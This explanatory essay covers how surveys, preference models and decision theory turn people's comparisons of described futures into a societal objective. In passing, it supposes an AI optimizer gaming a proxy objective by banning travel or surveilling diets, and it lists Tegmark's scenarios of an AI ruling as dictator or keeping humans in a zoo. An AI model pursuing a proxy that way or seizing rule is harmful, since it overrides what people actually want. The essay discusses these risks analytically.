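# Inferring a Society's Goals from People's Comparisons of Described Futures

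## How the method works

A government or company that plans decades ahead needs some idea of what people want the future to be like. One way to find out is to describe several possible futures, ask people which they prefer, and infer from their answers a goal that a planner or a machine could pursue. Researchers have tried versions of this method on national populations, and since 2023 some organizations have used related methods to collect public views on artificial intelligence.

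The method starts with described futures, which are texts, images or films that each present a possible state of society and leave most of its details open. People make comparisons by judging one described future better than another.

Economists like to infer what people want from what they do. Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, distinguish revealed preference, which comes from choices in actual markets, from stated preference, which comes from choices in a survey. Nobody has been able to buy or move to a society without cancer, so preferences about futures like that have to be stated in surveys. Environmental economists had the same problem with clean rivers and rare species, which are not sold in markets, and began asking people what they would pay for them. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, notes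 that such questions can cover future changes, but that economists still argue about whether the answers are valid.

### An example in five steps

Three invented futures will serve as the example from here on.

- Leisure: Most adults work two days a week and live about as comfortably as people do now. Machines do most of the remaining work.
- Health: Life is as it is today, except that cancer, heart disease, dementia and the other major diseases no longer exist. People still work, quarrel and grow old.
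- Expansion: Several million people live in permanent settlements on Mars and other planets. Ships run regularly between the settlements and Earth.

The first step is to write the descriptions, and this may already make the comparison uneven. Health is close to a future that Holden Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, describes as about the most conservative utopia possible, the present world without cancer. In Karnofsky's survey on fictional utopias, no full description reached an average of 4 on a five-point scale, while single properties such as "no one goes hungry" averaged 4.5 or more. Health adds little more than one such property to the present world, so it probably has an advantage from the start.

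The best real example is *A public opinion survey of four future scenarios for Australia in 2050* (Chambers, Costanza and colleagues, 2019), which presented four futures to a representative sample of 2,083 people. Each future combined a leaning toward either the individual or the community with the pursuit of either economic growth or a broader idea of well-being. The team described each one on a single page, under the same six headings, and added a short news bulletin from 2050. Earlier scenario projects had used names like "Fruits for a Few" and "Lame Duck", which made the intended judgment obvious. The Australian team chose more neutral names and tested them on a focus group: Strong Individualism, Free Enterprise, Coordinated Action and Community Well-being. Community Well-being still sounds much nicer than Strong Individualism, and some respondents objected to how the team had characterized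 the scenarios.

To collect the comparisons, researchers can ask respondents to rate Leisure, Health and Expansion out of ten, rank them, or choose a favorite from each pair. *Conjoint Analysis*, a guide for medical researchers, describes rating and ranking as easy for respondents but poor at forcing clear trade-offs. Choosing forces a trade-off but does not show the respondent's reasons, which researchers can ask for separately. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 1,041 people in 64 countries chose between two societies in which AI handles most tasks. One guaranteed everyone a job with shorter hours and better conditions; the other guaranteed an income and made work no longer central. Respondents preferred the society with guaranteed jobs by 52% to 39%, and when asked why, those who chose it repeatedly mentioned identity, purpose and social connection. The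 respondents were online and mostly under 35, so the figures do not represent any country's population. Leisure falls somewhere between these two societies, and a respondent's view of it may depend on which one it brings to mind.

The setting also varies. In a scenario survey, people rate or choose between described futures on a questionnaire, without discussing them first. In a deliberative poll (described in Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*), a random sample answers a set of questions, receives balanced briefing materials, talks in moderated groups, questions experts and politicians, and then answers the same questions again. In an alignment assembly, which the Collective Intelligence Project introduced in *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, members of the public meet online or in person to say what they want from AI, so that developers or governments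 can act on it. Of the three, only scenario surveys routinely present people with whole futures, while the others mostly deal with policies and principles.

The third step turns comparisons into numbers. A value function is a rule that gives each future a number, higher for futures a person prefers. For someone who ranks Health first, Leisure second and Expansion third, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 would do. So would 100, 2 and 1, because a ranking fixes the order and leaves the gaps open. To estimate the gaps, researchers usually assume that choices are somewhat noisy, and that people choose more consistently the further apart two options are in value. The common version of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents in the setting of AI training. For two futures A and B, with values v(A) and v(B), it reads:

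P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v(A) − v(B))))

If two futures have equal values, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If future A's value is higher by 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Fitting the model means searching for the values that make the observed choices most probable. AI companies use this method to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the fitted function then scores new ones.

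One person rarely answers enough questions for a good fit. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a technique that addresses this by estimating a few base functions from everybody's comparisons and treating each person's function as a weighted mixture of them. Suppose one base function rose with free time, another with health and a third with exploration. A handful of comparisons would then be enough to estimate a new respondent's three weights. Such a function can also score futures that nobody described, such as one with a three-day work week and half of today's cancer, and a planner will need those scores later.

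Now the individual values have to become one. A societal objective is a single value function or ranking meant to stand for what a whole population wants. Take 100 invented respondents:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Expansion | Health | Leisure |
| 35 | Leisure | Health | Expansion |
| 25 | Health | Leisure | Expansion |

If only first choices count, Expansion wins with 40. The Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Under that rule Health gets 225 points, Leisure 195 and Expansion 180, so Expansion falls from first to last on the same rankings. The rule mattered less in the Australian survey. Community Well-being, with 46% of first choices, came first however Chambers and colleagues counted, but second place went to Free Enterprise on first choices and to Coordinated Action on the Borda count.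 The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options avoids every difficulty of this sort.

Fitting one value function to everyone's pooled comparisons hides the choice of rule but does not avoid it. The table implies 300 pairwise choices, three for each person, and the Bradley–Terry model fitted to them gives about 0.6 for Health, 0.2 for Leisure and 0 for Expansion. This is the same order that the Borda count gives, though nobody had to choose that rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the general point that pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference", and that the fitting procedure can behave "like a hidden social welfare function", meaning a formula for the common good.

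The last step is to act on the result. A government that accepted the Borda count would move money from rockets to medical research. More generally, the objective goes to an optimizer, a human or artificial system that searches many possible actions for those that score highest on that objective. An AI system that can work through millions of plans is a much stronger optimizer than a ministry comparing six budgets. Most of the outcomes the AI system considers will match none of the three descriptions, so it needs a function that can score other outcomes too.

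Real uses have been more modest. Chambers and colleagues wanted to start a national discussion and guide policy. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists a project with OpenAI that ranked the US public's biggest concerns about AI risks, for use in testing models. It also lists one in which Anthropic trained a model on principles that about a thousand Americans helped write.

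### Forecasts, planning scenarios and policy polls

Several other kinds of research also ask people about the future or describe futures to them, and readers can easily take the results as statements of what people want.

Forecasting surveys measure what people expect to happen, which can differ from what they want. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports expectations collected in April and May 2026 from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. Someone could expect that and still wish for a future with less AI in it. Forecasts can also be checked against later events, which isn't possible for preferences. The Australian survey had both kinds of question.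 Community Well-being was the favorite, but when respondents said where the country was heading, 32% named Free Enterprise and 30% Strong Individualism. Anyone who mistook these expectations for preferences would have concluded that Australians wanted roughly the opposite of what they said they wanted.

Planners use scenarios to prepare for what might happen. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five futures: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They differ in, for example, how fast AI improves, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. Officials are meant to test their policies against each one, asking "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" The office doesn't say how likely the futures are or ask people to vote on them. A government needs a plan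 for Take-Off, with its severe risks from misaligned systems, even if every citizen would rank it last. Surveys of people's preferences can borrow from scenario planning, as Chambers and colleagues did when they developed their four futures from the standard types that planners use, but they lose the idea that futures can mix. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of all five scenarios, whereas a survey respondent has to treat the futures on offer as rivals.

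Polls on single policies are probably the easiest to confuse with the method. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of 2,000 US adults want strong regulation of AI development; the institute campaigns on the subject. Respondents in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation on a seven-point scale. But regulation is a means, so an answer about it combines what people want, what they believe regulation would do, and how far they trust those who would carry it out. Trust can affect answers a great deal. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked what people would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. But 67% chose cash sent directly to people when asked how a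 global AI fund should deliver its resources. The organization suspects that respondents want the services but do not trust governments to provide them.

People asked about a single proposal also don't have to weigh it against alternatives. *How to Achieve a Healthier and More Sustainable Europe by 2040* (Zvěřinová, Máca and colleagues, 2020) offered people in five European countries a choice of four futures. Among those who saw the housing version, 44% in Spain and 25% in the Czech Republic chose the future with connected renewable-energy systems. In the EU's own opinion poll, 98% of people in Spain and 82% in the Czech Republic had agreed that the EU should encourage investment in renewable energy. Both results can be true, because people who favor such investment in general may still prefer one of the other three futures.

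### Three doubts

Even a survey that avoids these confusions may not yield a goal worth pursuing. People's answers may change when the same options are presented in different words, order or format, which is called the framing effect. "Most adults work two days a week" could just as accurately read "most adults have no work five days a week", and fewer people might then choose Leisure. Results can also depend on which part of a future the survey describes. Zvěřinová and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one area of life. Among people who read about parks, the favorite in all five countries was a future called "Our circular community". Among those who read about food, it was "One for all, all for one" in four of the five. The descriptions differed in content, so this is not purely a framing effect, but a researcher who could include only one of these topics would have reported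 a different winner depending on which one they chose.

Another doubt concerns lived outcomes, because people may choose sincerely between fairly worded descriptions and still not like what they get. A person who picks Leisure may be picturing long weekends with friends, and may find after a year that they miss their colleagues. A two-sentence description cannot settle whether that will happen, and a page with a news bulletin may not either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined people comparing whole films of their possible future lives.

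Optimizing a societal objective could go wrong because the objective is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what people care about. People who voted for Health were voting for the world they know, but without disease. If the fitted function mostly records that less disease is better, a strong optimizer might score highest by banning travel and crowds, or by putting everyone's diet under surveillance. Respondents never compared Health with that outcome, so their answers provide no evidence against it.

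## What people rank when they rank a description

The description of Health leaves out how people came to be free of disease. Respondents have to assume something, and most will probably assume ordinary medicine rather than compulsory diets. The description of Leisure leaves out whether people spend their free days with friends or alone, who owns the machines, and what happens to people whose only company was at work. Each way of filling in all these details is a possible world, and a short description fits an enormous number of them. A person who ranks the description has to judge these worlds together, without knowing which one would come about. The ranking therefore depends on both what the person values and what else they expect to be true if the description came true.

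The philosopher Richard Jeffrey put this into a formula in *The Logic of Decision*, which first appeared in 1965. For a described future, it reads:

V(D) = Σ P(w | D) × V(w)

D is the description, and w is a world that fits it. V(w) is the value the person places on that world. P(w | D), the probability of w given D, is how likely the person thinks that world is, supposing the description comes true. Σ means the sum over all the worlds that fit. V(D), the value of the description, is therefore an average in which more likely worlds count for more.

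Nobody can list every world, but the formula also works with groups of worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that a person can divide D into cases as coarsely or finely as they like, as long as the cases cover all of D without overlapping. Two cases are enough for Leisure: a sociable one, in which people spend much of their free time together, and an aimless one, in which most of them drift.

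Take two people, Ines and Paul, with identical values. Both put a sociable Leisure at 90, an aimless Leisure at 20 and Health at 50. Ines thinks that if Leisure came about, it would be sociable with a probability of 60%. Paul thinks 30%. Their scores for Leisure are:

Ines: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62

Paul: 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41

So Ines ranks Leisure above Health and Paul ranks Health above Leisure, although they agree completely about what makes a future good. Anyone with these values will prefer Leisure if they think the chance that it turns out sociable is above about 43%. If a news story about lonely pensioners lowered Ines's estimate to 40%, her score for Leisure would fall to 48 and she would switch to Health, even though her values hadn't changed.

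Research on training AI agents on people's comparisons offers some experimental evidence that beliefs affect comparisons in this way. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about the agent's capabilities significantly affected which behavior they preferred. Simple interventions could change those beliefs. People know far less about how a society with a two-day working week would turn out, so beliefs may well matter more when they compare whole futures.

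Anyone who overlooks these beliefs can draw a badly wrong conclusion about values. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. One path takes the robot a single step to the left edge, and the other takes it two steps along the ordinary route. If the person believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, they will prefer the path to the edge. But if the edge is really a dead end, an AI system that knows this and assumes the person does too will infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge. A planner who was confident that Leisure would be sociable could make the same mistake and conclude from Paul's ranking that he doesn't care for free time.

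### Small worlds and the grand world

The statistician Leonard Savage ran into the problem of missing detail in the 1950s, while developing a theory of rational choice. He distinguished the grand world, which includes everything that could matter to a person, from a small world, a simplified version with only the possibilities somebody has chosen to consider. Savage's son, in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), quotes him on two proverbs. "Look before you leap" stands for planning everything in advance, and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it" stands for the opposite. Savage's theory formalized the first, but he thought it "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" that way, or to play chess. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, notes that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world, because a person can think through every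 possibility beforehand only in a small world.

Gyntelberg and Hansen (2009), in *Subjective expected utility theory with "small worlds"*, model a small world as something the decision maker creates for each situation from the events that seem relevant. A described future is also a small world, and each respondent may create a different one from the same description. Ines and Paul both thought about company, but another respondent might read the same two sentences and think mainly about who owns the machines. A researcher who asks only about company will misread that respondent's answer.

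An outcome that looks definite in a small world is still a gamble in the grand one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. If lemonade is better on hot days, "I drink lemonade this weekend" has no fixed value, so the outcome has to include the weather. If the person may be sharing the drink with a friend, the outcome also has to include whether the friend likes lemonade. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage said that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of this difficulty. Health, to which Ines and Paul give 50, is a gamble of the same kind. A world without the major diseases might have many more old people, and its value could depend heavily on whether anyone had worked out how to pay their pensions.

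### Why rankings cannot separate belief from value

Even a large number of rankings may not reveal which part of an answer is belief and which is value. A third respondent, Ruth, agrees with Paul that Leisure has only a 30% chance of being sociable, but she wouldn't much mind an aimless one. She values a sociable Leisure at 90, an aimless one at 50 and Health at about 57. Her score for Leisure is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62, the same as Ines's.

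Now suppose a researcher asks both women to rank every option that can be made from the three cases, including vague ones such as "either a sociable Leisure or Health, but you don't know which". To score these, each woman also needs a view of how likely the futures are. Suppose that Ines thinks Leisure and Health equally likely, and that Ruth gives Health 55% and Leisure 45%. Jeffrey's formula then gives these scores:

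| Option | Ines | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable Leisure | 90 | 90 |
| Sociable Leisure or Health | 65 | 64 |
| Leisure of either kind | 62 | 62 |
| Any of the three | 56 | 59 |
| Health | 50 | 57 |
| Aimless Leisure or Health | 41 | 54 |
| Aimless Leisure | 20 | 50 |

Ines and Ruth rank the descriptions in the same order, so a researcher who had only their rankings could not tell them apart. But Ines thinks a sociable Leisure is twice as likely as Ruth does, and she dreads an aimless one far more.

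Splitting the cases more finely wouldn't necessarily help. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out conditions under which a person's preferences fit Jeffrey's formula, but even when preferences meet all of these conditions, more than one combination of beliefs and values can usually produce the same preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the beliefs in two such combinations can even differ on which of two events is more likely. The exception is a person for whom there is no limit to how good or bad things can get.

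Savage did prove that preferences can determine both beliefs and values, but he assumed much richer preferences. In his theory, a person ranks every assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including impossible ones. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, give the example of a traveler whose flight may be canceled. Savage's theory requires the traveler to consider arriving by plane, or something exactly as good, even in the state where the plane never took off. Gaifman and Liu show that a weaker assumption is enough for choices with finitely many outcomes. A survey about futures based on Savage's version would have to ask people how much they would like living comfortably on two days' work in a world where the economy had collapsed.

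Marklund and Van Roy offer a more practical way out. They consider people who compare short stretches of events, such as a few moves in a game, and they score each stretch by adding up the rewards along the way and then adding the person's estimate of everything that comes afterward:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

Here r is the reward for taking an action a in a situation s, and V(s_T) is the value the person expects from the final situation onward. When two stretches end in the same situation, the last term cancels out, so a preference between them depends only on the rewards. Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward function that fits all of a person's comparisons in this way also gives their preferences between complete futures, even if the person's expectations are wrong. For example, a chess player may repeatedly choose to capture the queen, and the method can still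 recover that they care only about winning.

The proof assumes that the person has one consistent picture of how events continue and believes that no stretch of events has a lasting effect. These assumptions are more plausible for a robot on a grid than for a choice of civilization. Some people would choose Expansion because they think its effects would be permanent. A survey with three described futures also has no pairs that reach the same end by different routes, so nothing cancels out when people compare them.

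### The pointers problem

Jeffrey's formula assumes that a person can attach values to worlds. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth questions this in *The Pointers Problem*. He imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. If the system includes a few mass graves, probably in pictures of news broadcasts, the person ranks that world low. From these rankings, the system may learn only that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

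The person wanted there to be no genocide, whether or not anyone showed them evidence of it. Wentworth argues that most human values are like this. People care about things they infer and cannot directly observe, such as whether a smiling stranger is happy. Statisticians call such quantities in a model latent variables. An AI system trying to serve someone's values has to find out what in the real world, if anything, corresponds to the latent variables in that person's model of the world. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because such variables feel to the person like pointers to real things.

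Sometimes people's values refer to things that don't exist. Someone may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI system should do about that wish. Similarly, a respondent might put Expansion first because they believe settling the planets would fulfill humanity's destiny. If humanity has no destiny, information about Mars can't show whether Expansion satisfies this person's values. Paul's pessimism about Leisure differs because a better forecast could correct it.

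How much this matters for surveys depends on which concepts people have in mind. Wentworth accepts that many concepts match something real. Trees, for example, form a repeating pattern that even an alien with a very different view of the world could recognize. Pain and loneliness probably match something real too, so a planner can make reasonable sense of a preference for Health. "Meaningful work" and "a free society" are harder to interpret because two people may use the same words for different things.

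Stated preferences do have one advantage here, because researchers can use a survey to ask people how much they care about others whom their choices will never affect. As Wentworth notes, a person's own choices cannot show this.

### Asking for more than a ranking

If rankings mix beliefs with values, asking about beliefs as well can help separate them. The philosopher James Joyce showed that adding judgments about which of two things is more likely, if they meet certain conditions, is enough to make the beliefs and values in Jeffrey's theory unique (apart from the choice of scale). But if Ines told a researcher that Leisure was 60% likely to be sociable, a score of 62 would fit values of 90 for the sociable version and 20 for the other, and also values of 70 and 50. The researcher would also have to ask her how good each version would be.

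With those answers, a planner can replace people's guesses with better estimates. Suppose good evidence put the chance of a sociable Leisure at 35%. Leisure would then be worth 44.5 to both Ines and Paul, and both would prefer Health. Ruth would score Leisure at 64 and still prefer it. Ines and Ruth would now disagree, even though their original rankings were identical. Ines and Paul would agree, since they had differed only in their guesses about Leisure.

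Some of the drawbacks are practical. Ten yes-or-no details give 1,024 versions of Leisure, so the researcher has to pick a few and may leave out the one respondents are thinking of. People may also report hopes as probabilities, and nobody can check a forecast about a society that never comes about. But the political drawback seems more serious to me than any of these.

 

Ines ranked Leisure first, but a government that acted on the corrected score would give her Health. The government would also need someone to supply the 35% figure, and whoever supplied it could decide the result.

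Another option is to write the missing details into the description. If the text stated that most people spend their free days with friends and family, Ines and Paul would both score Leisure at 90, but they would be judging a different future. A government can shorten the working week, but it can't guarantee that people will spend the extra time with friends and family. A vote for a future where they do gives the government little help in deciding whether to shorten the week.

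Adding detail can also keep changing people's rankings. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) attributes to Savage an ideal in which everything relevant is already implicit in a person's choice, so spelling it out cannot change the choice, but says that in practice such changes are "a fact of life". The economist Dietrich distinguishes descriptions that are too coarse from descriptions that omit a possibility altogether, as when a planner chooses a site for a nuclear power plant on an island without foreseeing a tsunami. A longer description can fix coarseness, but writers can't include possibilities that haven't occurred to them.

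Researchers can also ask people for their reasons, as the Collective Intelligence Project did with respondents who preferred guaranteed jobs. Ines might answer "I'd finally see my friends" and Paul "most people would just drift". Unlike their rankings, these answers show that the two share a value but expect different outcomes. They don't show how much either person cares about company compared with health, or how likely each thinks company is. Someone also has to read thousands of such answers and decide what each one means. People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Wentworth assumes that a person has some insight into their own model of the world, but that this insight is incomplete and not fully reliable.

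Asking people to explain their rankings is probably most useful before the main survey. A researcher could ask a small group for their reasons, learn which versions of Leisure they had in mind, and then ask the full sample how likely and how good each version would be. This would still miss any version the small group didn't imagine, but the researcher would no longer be choosing the versions alone.

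## Surveys that ask people to judge whole futures

In most surveys of whole futures, people have to imagine the details that the descriptions leave out. One survey with unusually many respondents accompanied the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. The book presents twelve futures that could unfold over the coming millennia, depending on whether anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI with general intelligence far beyond the human level. In one, an AI rules as a benevolent dictator. In others, humans keep a superintelligence captive and make it work for them, an AI keeps some humans as a zoo keeps animals, or humanity wipes itself out before building a superintelligence.

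Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, published answers from the first 14,866 people to take part. They picked the future they preferred from twelve, and also said whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it and whether life should spread into the cosmos. Tegmark charted their preferences among the futures and planned to update the chart as more answers came in.

These respondents were volunteers, and many had presumably heard of the survey through the book or Tegmark's institute, so they probably cared more about AI than most people do. The percentages may therefore be less accurate than those from a random sample of that size, which would be accurate to within about one point. Chambers and colleagues' representative sample of Australians is much better evidence of what a country wants, though it was only a seventh as large.

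Tegmark's short summaries also make some of the comparisons easy. He writes that most people under the benevolent dictator think its rule is a good thing, and that the humans in the zoo lament their fate. A respondent who reads this doesn't have to work out what living there would be like. Their answer may mostly reflect a preference for happy people over unhappy ones, in which case a planner learns little about whether the respondent would accept an AI ruler.

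### Why utopias score badly

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky describes trying to learn whether any description of a much better world appeals to most people. He looked for social scientists who studied the question and found mainly literary scholars, who often seemed to use "utopian" as an insult. He then took the most appealing utopias he could find in existing writing, added some of his own, and had several hundred people rate them through Positly, an online survey service. All of the utopias averaged below 4 out of 5.

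The highest-scoring utopia was about freedom. People in it can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy and sell anything, and they choose their own daily activities and their children's education. Advanced technology lets everyone afford whatever they want, and everyone is happy and has strong friendships. Karnofsky compares it to the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a framework in which people who dislike their community can leave and start another. Karnofsky hadn't expected it to score best, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had written around government "performed horribly".

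*What if AI development goes well?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this as support for the view that people dislike utopias without room for different ways of life. That may be right, but the winning text also guarantees wealth, happiness and friends, which would improve almost any description. A version that didn't mention happiness, wealth or fulfillment came third, so freedom probably has some appeal of its own. But that version still says people can do whatever they want, which a reader could easily take to mean that they can afford to.

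Karnofsky thinks utopias fail because they tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because a world without conflict has little room for the challenges that give people satisfaction, or for the shared troubles that often lead to friendships. They sound homogeneous because a vivid description has to show people doing particular things, and any particular way of life appeals to only a small part of the population. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, so they feel that something is missing in an unfamiliar world.

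Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, a utopian novel in which people work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and other things they enjoy. He grants that each sentence in a summary of the book sounds like an improvement on life today. Yet when he pictured the place, he saw fake smiles and people half-heartedly playing tennis while wondering what it was all for. His impression worsened when he read that the community raises children communally and that thanking someone is taboo. In terms of Jeffrey's formula, each new detail made the bad versions of Walden Two seem more likely to him. Leisure resembles the first half of that summary, so some respondents will probably imagine the same aimlessness.

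A writer can avoid the problem by staying abstract. The freedom utopia doesn't describe anyone's day, so readers can assume they would keep whatever they like about their own. But Karnofsky points out that an abstract utopia is hard to picture and therefore not very compelling.

A high rating for a vague description is also hard to act on. Ines would probably imagine a free society in which her friends have time for her, while Paul might imagine one in which people still have steady jobs. Both could give it 5 out of 5, and a government would learn nothing about whether to shorten the working week. It would learn something if it included the length of the working week in the description, but then at least one of them would lower their score.

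### Trading one good against another

Economists have asked people to compare separate aspects of a good life rather than whole futures. For *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, such as "your health" and "equality of opportunity in your nation". They gave 4,608 American adults 30 choices each between two options that differed on a few of these aspects. For example, Option 1 might be "much higher" on health and Option 2 "much higher" on social status. They asked respondents to assume that the difference would last four years and that everything else would stay equal.

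A computer picked the aspects and the size of the differences at random. This let the researchers estimate how strongly each aspect pulled people toward an option. The estimates work as weights in a sum:

change in well-being ≈ b₁ × Δw₁ + b₂ × Δw₂ + …

Each Δw is the change in one aspect, and b is that aspect's weight. In choices about their own lives, people gave the highest weight, 0.46, to the overall well-being of themselves and their family. Being a good, moral person had a weight of 0.40. When respondents voted on policies that would affect the whole nation, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had the highest weight, 0.39, while economic growth ranked in the middle. Equality of opportunity had a weight of 0.24 and equality of income 0.16, which add up to 0.40. By these figures, a country that became much less corrupt would gain about as much as one that became much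 more equal in both opportunity and income.

A planner could use a sum like this to score policies that nobody had described to the respondents. Its weights also show where people disagree. When people made choices about their own lives, the weights were similar for liberals and conservatives, men and women, and rich and poor. People differed more when they voted on national policy. The condition of animals, nature and the environment ranked first among liberals and 113th among conservatives. People's ability to have and raise children ranked 8th among conservatives and 111th among liberals.

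Benjamin and colleagues assume that people's stated preferences are an unbiased measure of what they want, but they call this central assumption "surely wrong". Social status, power over other people and having a higher income than others all had estimated values near zero or below, although much other research indicates that people care a great deal about such things. The researchers suspect that respondents stated the preferences they would like to have. They add that these preferences may be the better guide to welfare. This view has some merit in a survey about the future, because few people would want a government to plan for more envy, even if envy explains a lot of what they buy.

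The respondents came from an online panel and were more often married, white and college-educated than Americans in general. The method was also cruder than necessary, because "much higher" can mean different amounts to different people. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) therefore used more than half a million choices from 896 people to estimate how much people would give up for each point on a scale from 0 to 100. Family, money and health came first, "not necessarily in this order". Preferences differed greatly within demographic groups but not between them. Two women of the same age and income may want quite different things, even if the average woman and the average man agree. An objective for society based on averages could therefore look the same for every group but suit few individuals.

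### How much of a good thing people want

The weights in these studies describe small changes from the present. Benjamin and colleagues note that their index can rank only some outcomes when changes are large. Leisure, Health and Expansion are all very large changes.

Small steps can mislead partly because people may want more of something without wanting as much of it as possible. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues tested the common assumption that people would choose the highest possible level of any good thing if nothing stood in their way. They asked 2,392 participants in one study and 6,239 in another what level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, longevity and intelligence they would choose for themselves. Hornsey's summary, in ScienceBlog's *Around the world, people have surprisingly modest notions of the ‘ideal’ life*, was that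 people "wanted about 75% of a good thing".

Suppose that someone's ideal amount of freedom is 75 on a scale from 0 to 100, that they have 55 now, and that a future gets worse for them with the square of its distance from 75:

| Freedom | Value |
|---|---|
| 55 (today) | −400 |
| 65 | −100 |
| 75 (ideal) | 0 |
| 95 | −400 |
| 100 | −625 |

If a researcher asks this person to choose between 55 and 65, they will choose 65. A value function that adds up weights will then score more freedom higher at every level and rank 100 best, even though 100 is worse than today for this person. The researcher could find this out by also asking about 95 and 100, if this person can imagine that much freedom.

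The modest ideals might partly reflect some respondents' habit of avoiding the ends of any scale. Cultural differences offer a rough check. People in what Hornsey's team call holistic cultures, which emphasize contradiction, change and context, chose more moderate ideals for themselves than people elsewhere. Medical Xpress (2018) reports no such differences in the ideal levels people chose for society. If people in holistic cultures simply avoided high numbers, they should have done so in both sets of questions.

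People across cultures agreed about ideal societies when they could set each level as they liked, without giving anything up for it. This agreement may therefore be less useful than it seems for defining a societal objective. The American liberals and conservatives disagreed when they had to choose. People can have the same picture of a perfect society and still disagree about what to fix first, which is mostly what a government with a limited budget has to decide.

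### Whether the people in it are kind

Respondents may also care about something that scenario writers tend to leave out. *Collective futures*, by Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, reports eight small studies with 595 participants in total. Participants imagined their society in 2050 after a particular change, such as successful action on climate change, relaxed abortion laws, legal marijuana or more power for a religious group. They rated how this society would differ from today's in problems such as crime and inequality, in progress in areas such as education and technology, in people's values, and in how warm, competent and moral people would be. The researchers then compared these ratings with present support for the change.

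The main result was that only benevolence, meaning how warm and moral people would be, was consistently linked to support. Crime and technology, which fill most descriptions of the future, did not predict support as consistently. The economist Robin Hanson discusses this result in *What About The Future Matters?*

If this is right, the descriptions of Leisure, Health and Expansion all omit the detail that matters most, which is how people treat each other. Respondents will supply it themselves. The sociable society Ines imagines in Leisure is more benevolent than the aimless one Paul imagines, and their disagreement may be typical of how people judge such texts.

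The eight studies were small, averaging about 74 people each. The direction of cause is also unclear, since someone who already supports legal marijuana has a motive to predict that it would make people nicer. Hanson doubts that the answers reflect much concern for the distant future. He suggests that people say they want a nicer society to show their associates that they support good norms. This would fit the low weights that people gave to status and power in the study by Benjamin and colleagues, although those respondents answered anonymously online and had little reason to impress anyone.

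Campaigners can use the finding whatever the explanation. In Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013), Bain advises governments to include community building in their proposals even when a policy has another purpose. His example is Salina, a conservative city in Kansas, where a local project persuaded residents to save energy and adopt renewable sources by talking about improving the city rather than about climate change. A survey writer could similarly add a sentence to Expansion about how settlers look after each other, which might raise its score a good deal without changing anyone's view of space travel.

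### Futures that respondents write themselves

Some researchers let respondents describe the future themselves. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) described two imaginary technologies to 295 people in the United States. "Tech-X" resembled the chatbots and image generators of the time. "Tech-X 10" was five to ten years away, had expert-level knowledge, and could solve problems creatively and connect to other devices. By late 2026, commercial AI systems matched much of the description of Tech-X 10.

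Participants listed tasks that each technology could do and picked the one it would change most. They then described who would benefit if developers built this application, and who would suffer if it failed or if someone misused it. Next, they imagined that nobody ever built it, or that the government banned it, and described the resulting harms and benefits. Finally, they said whether developers should go ahead. This took about 25 minutes, far longer than most people would spend on a two-sentence scenario.

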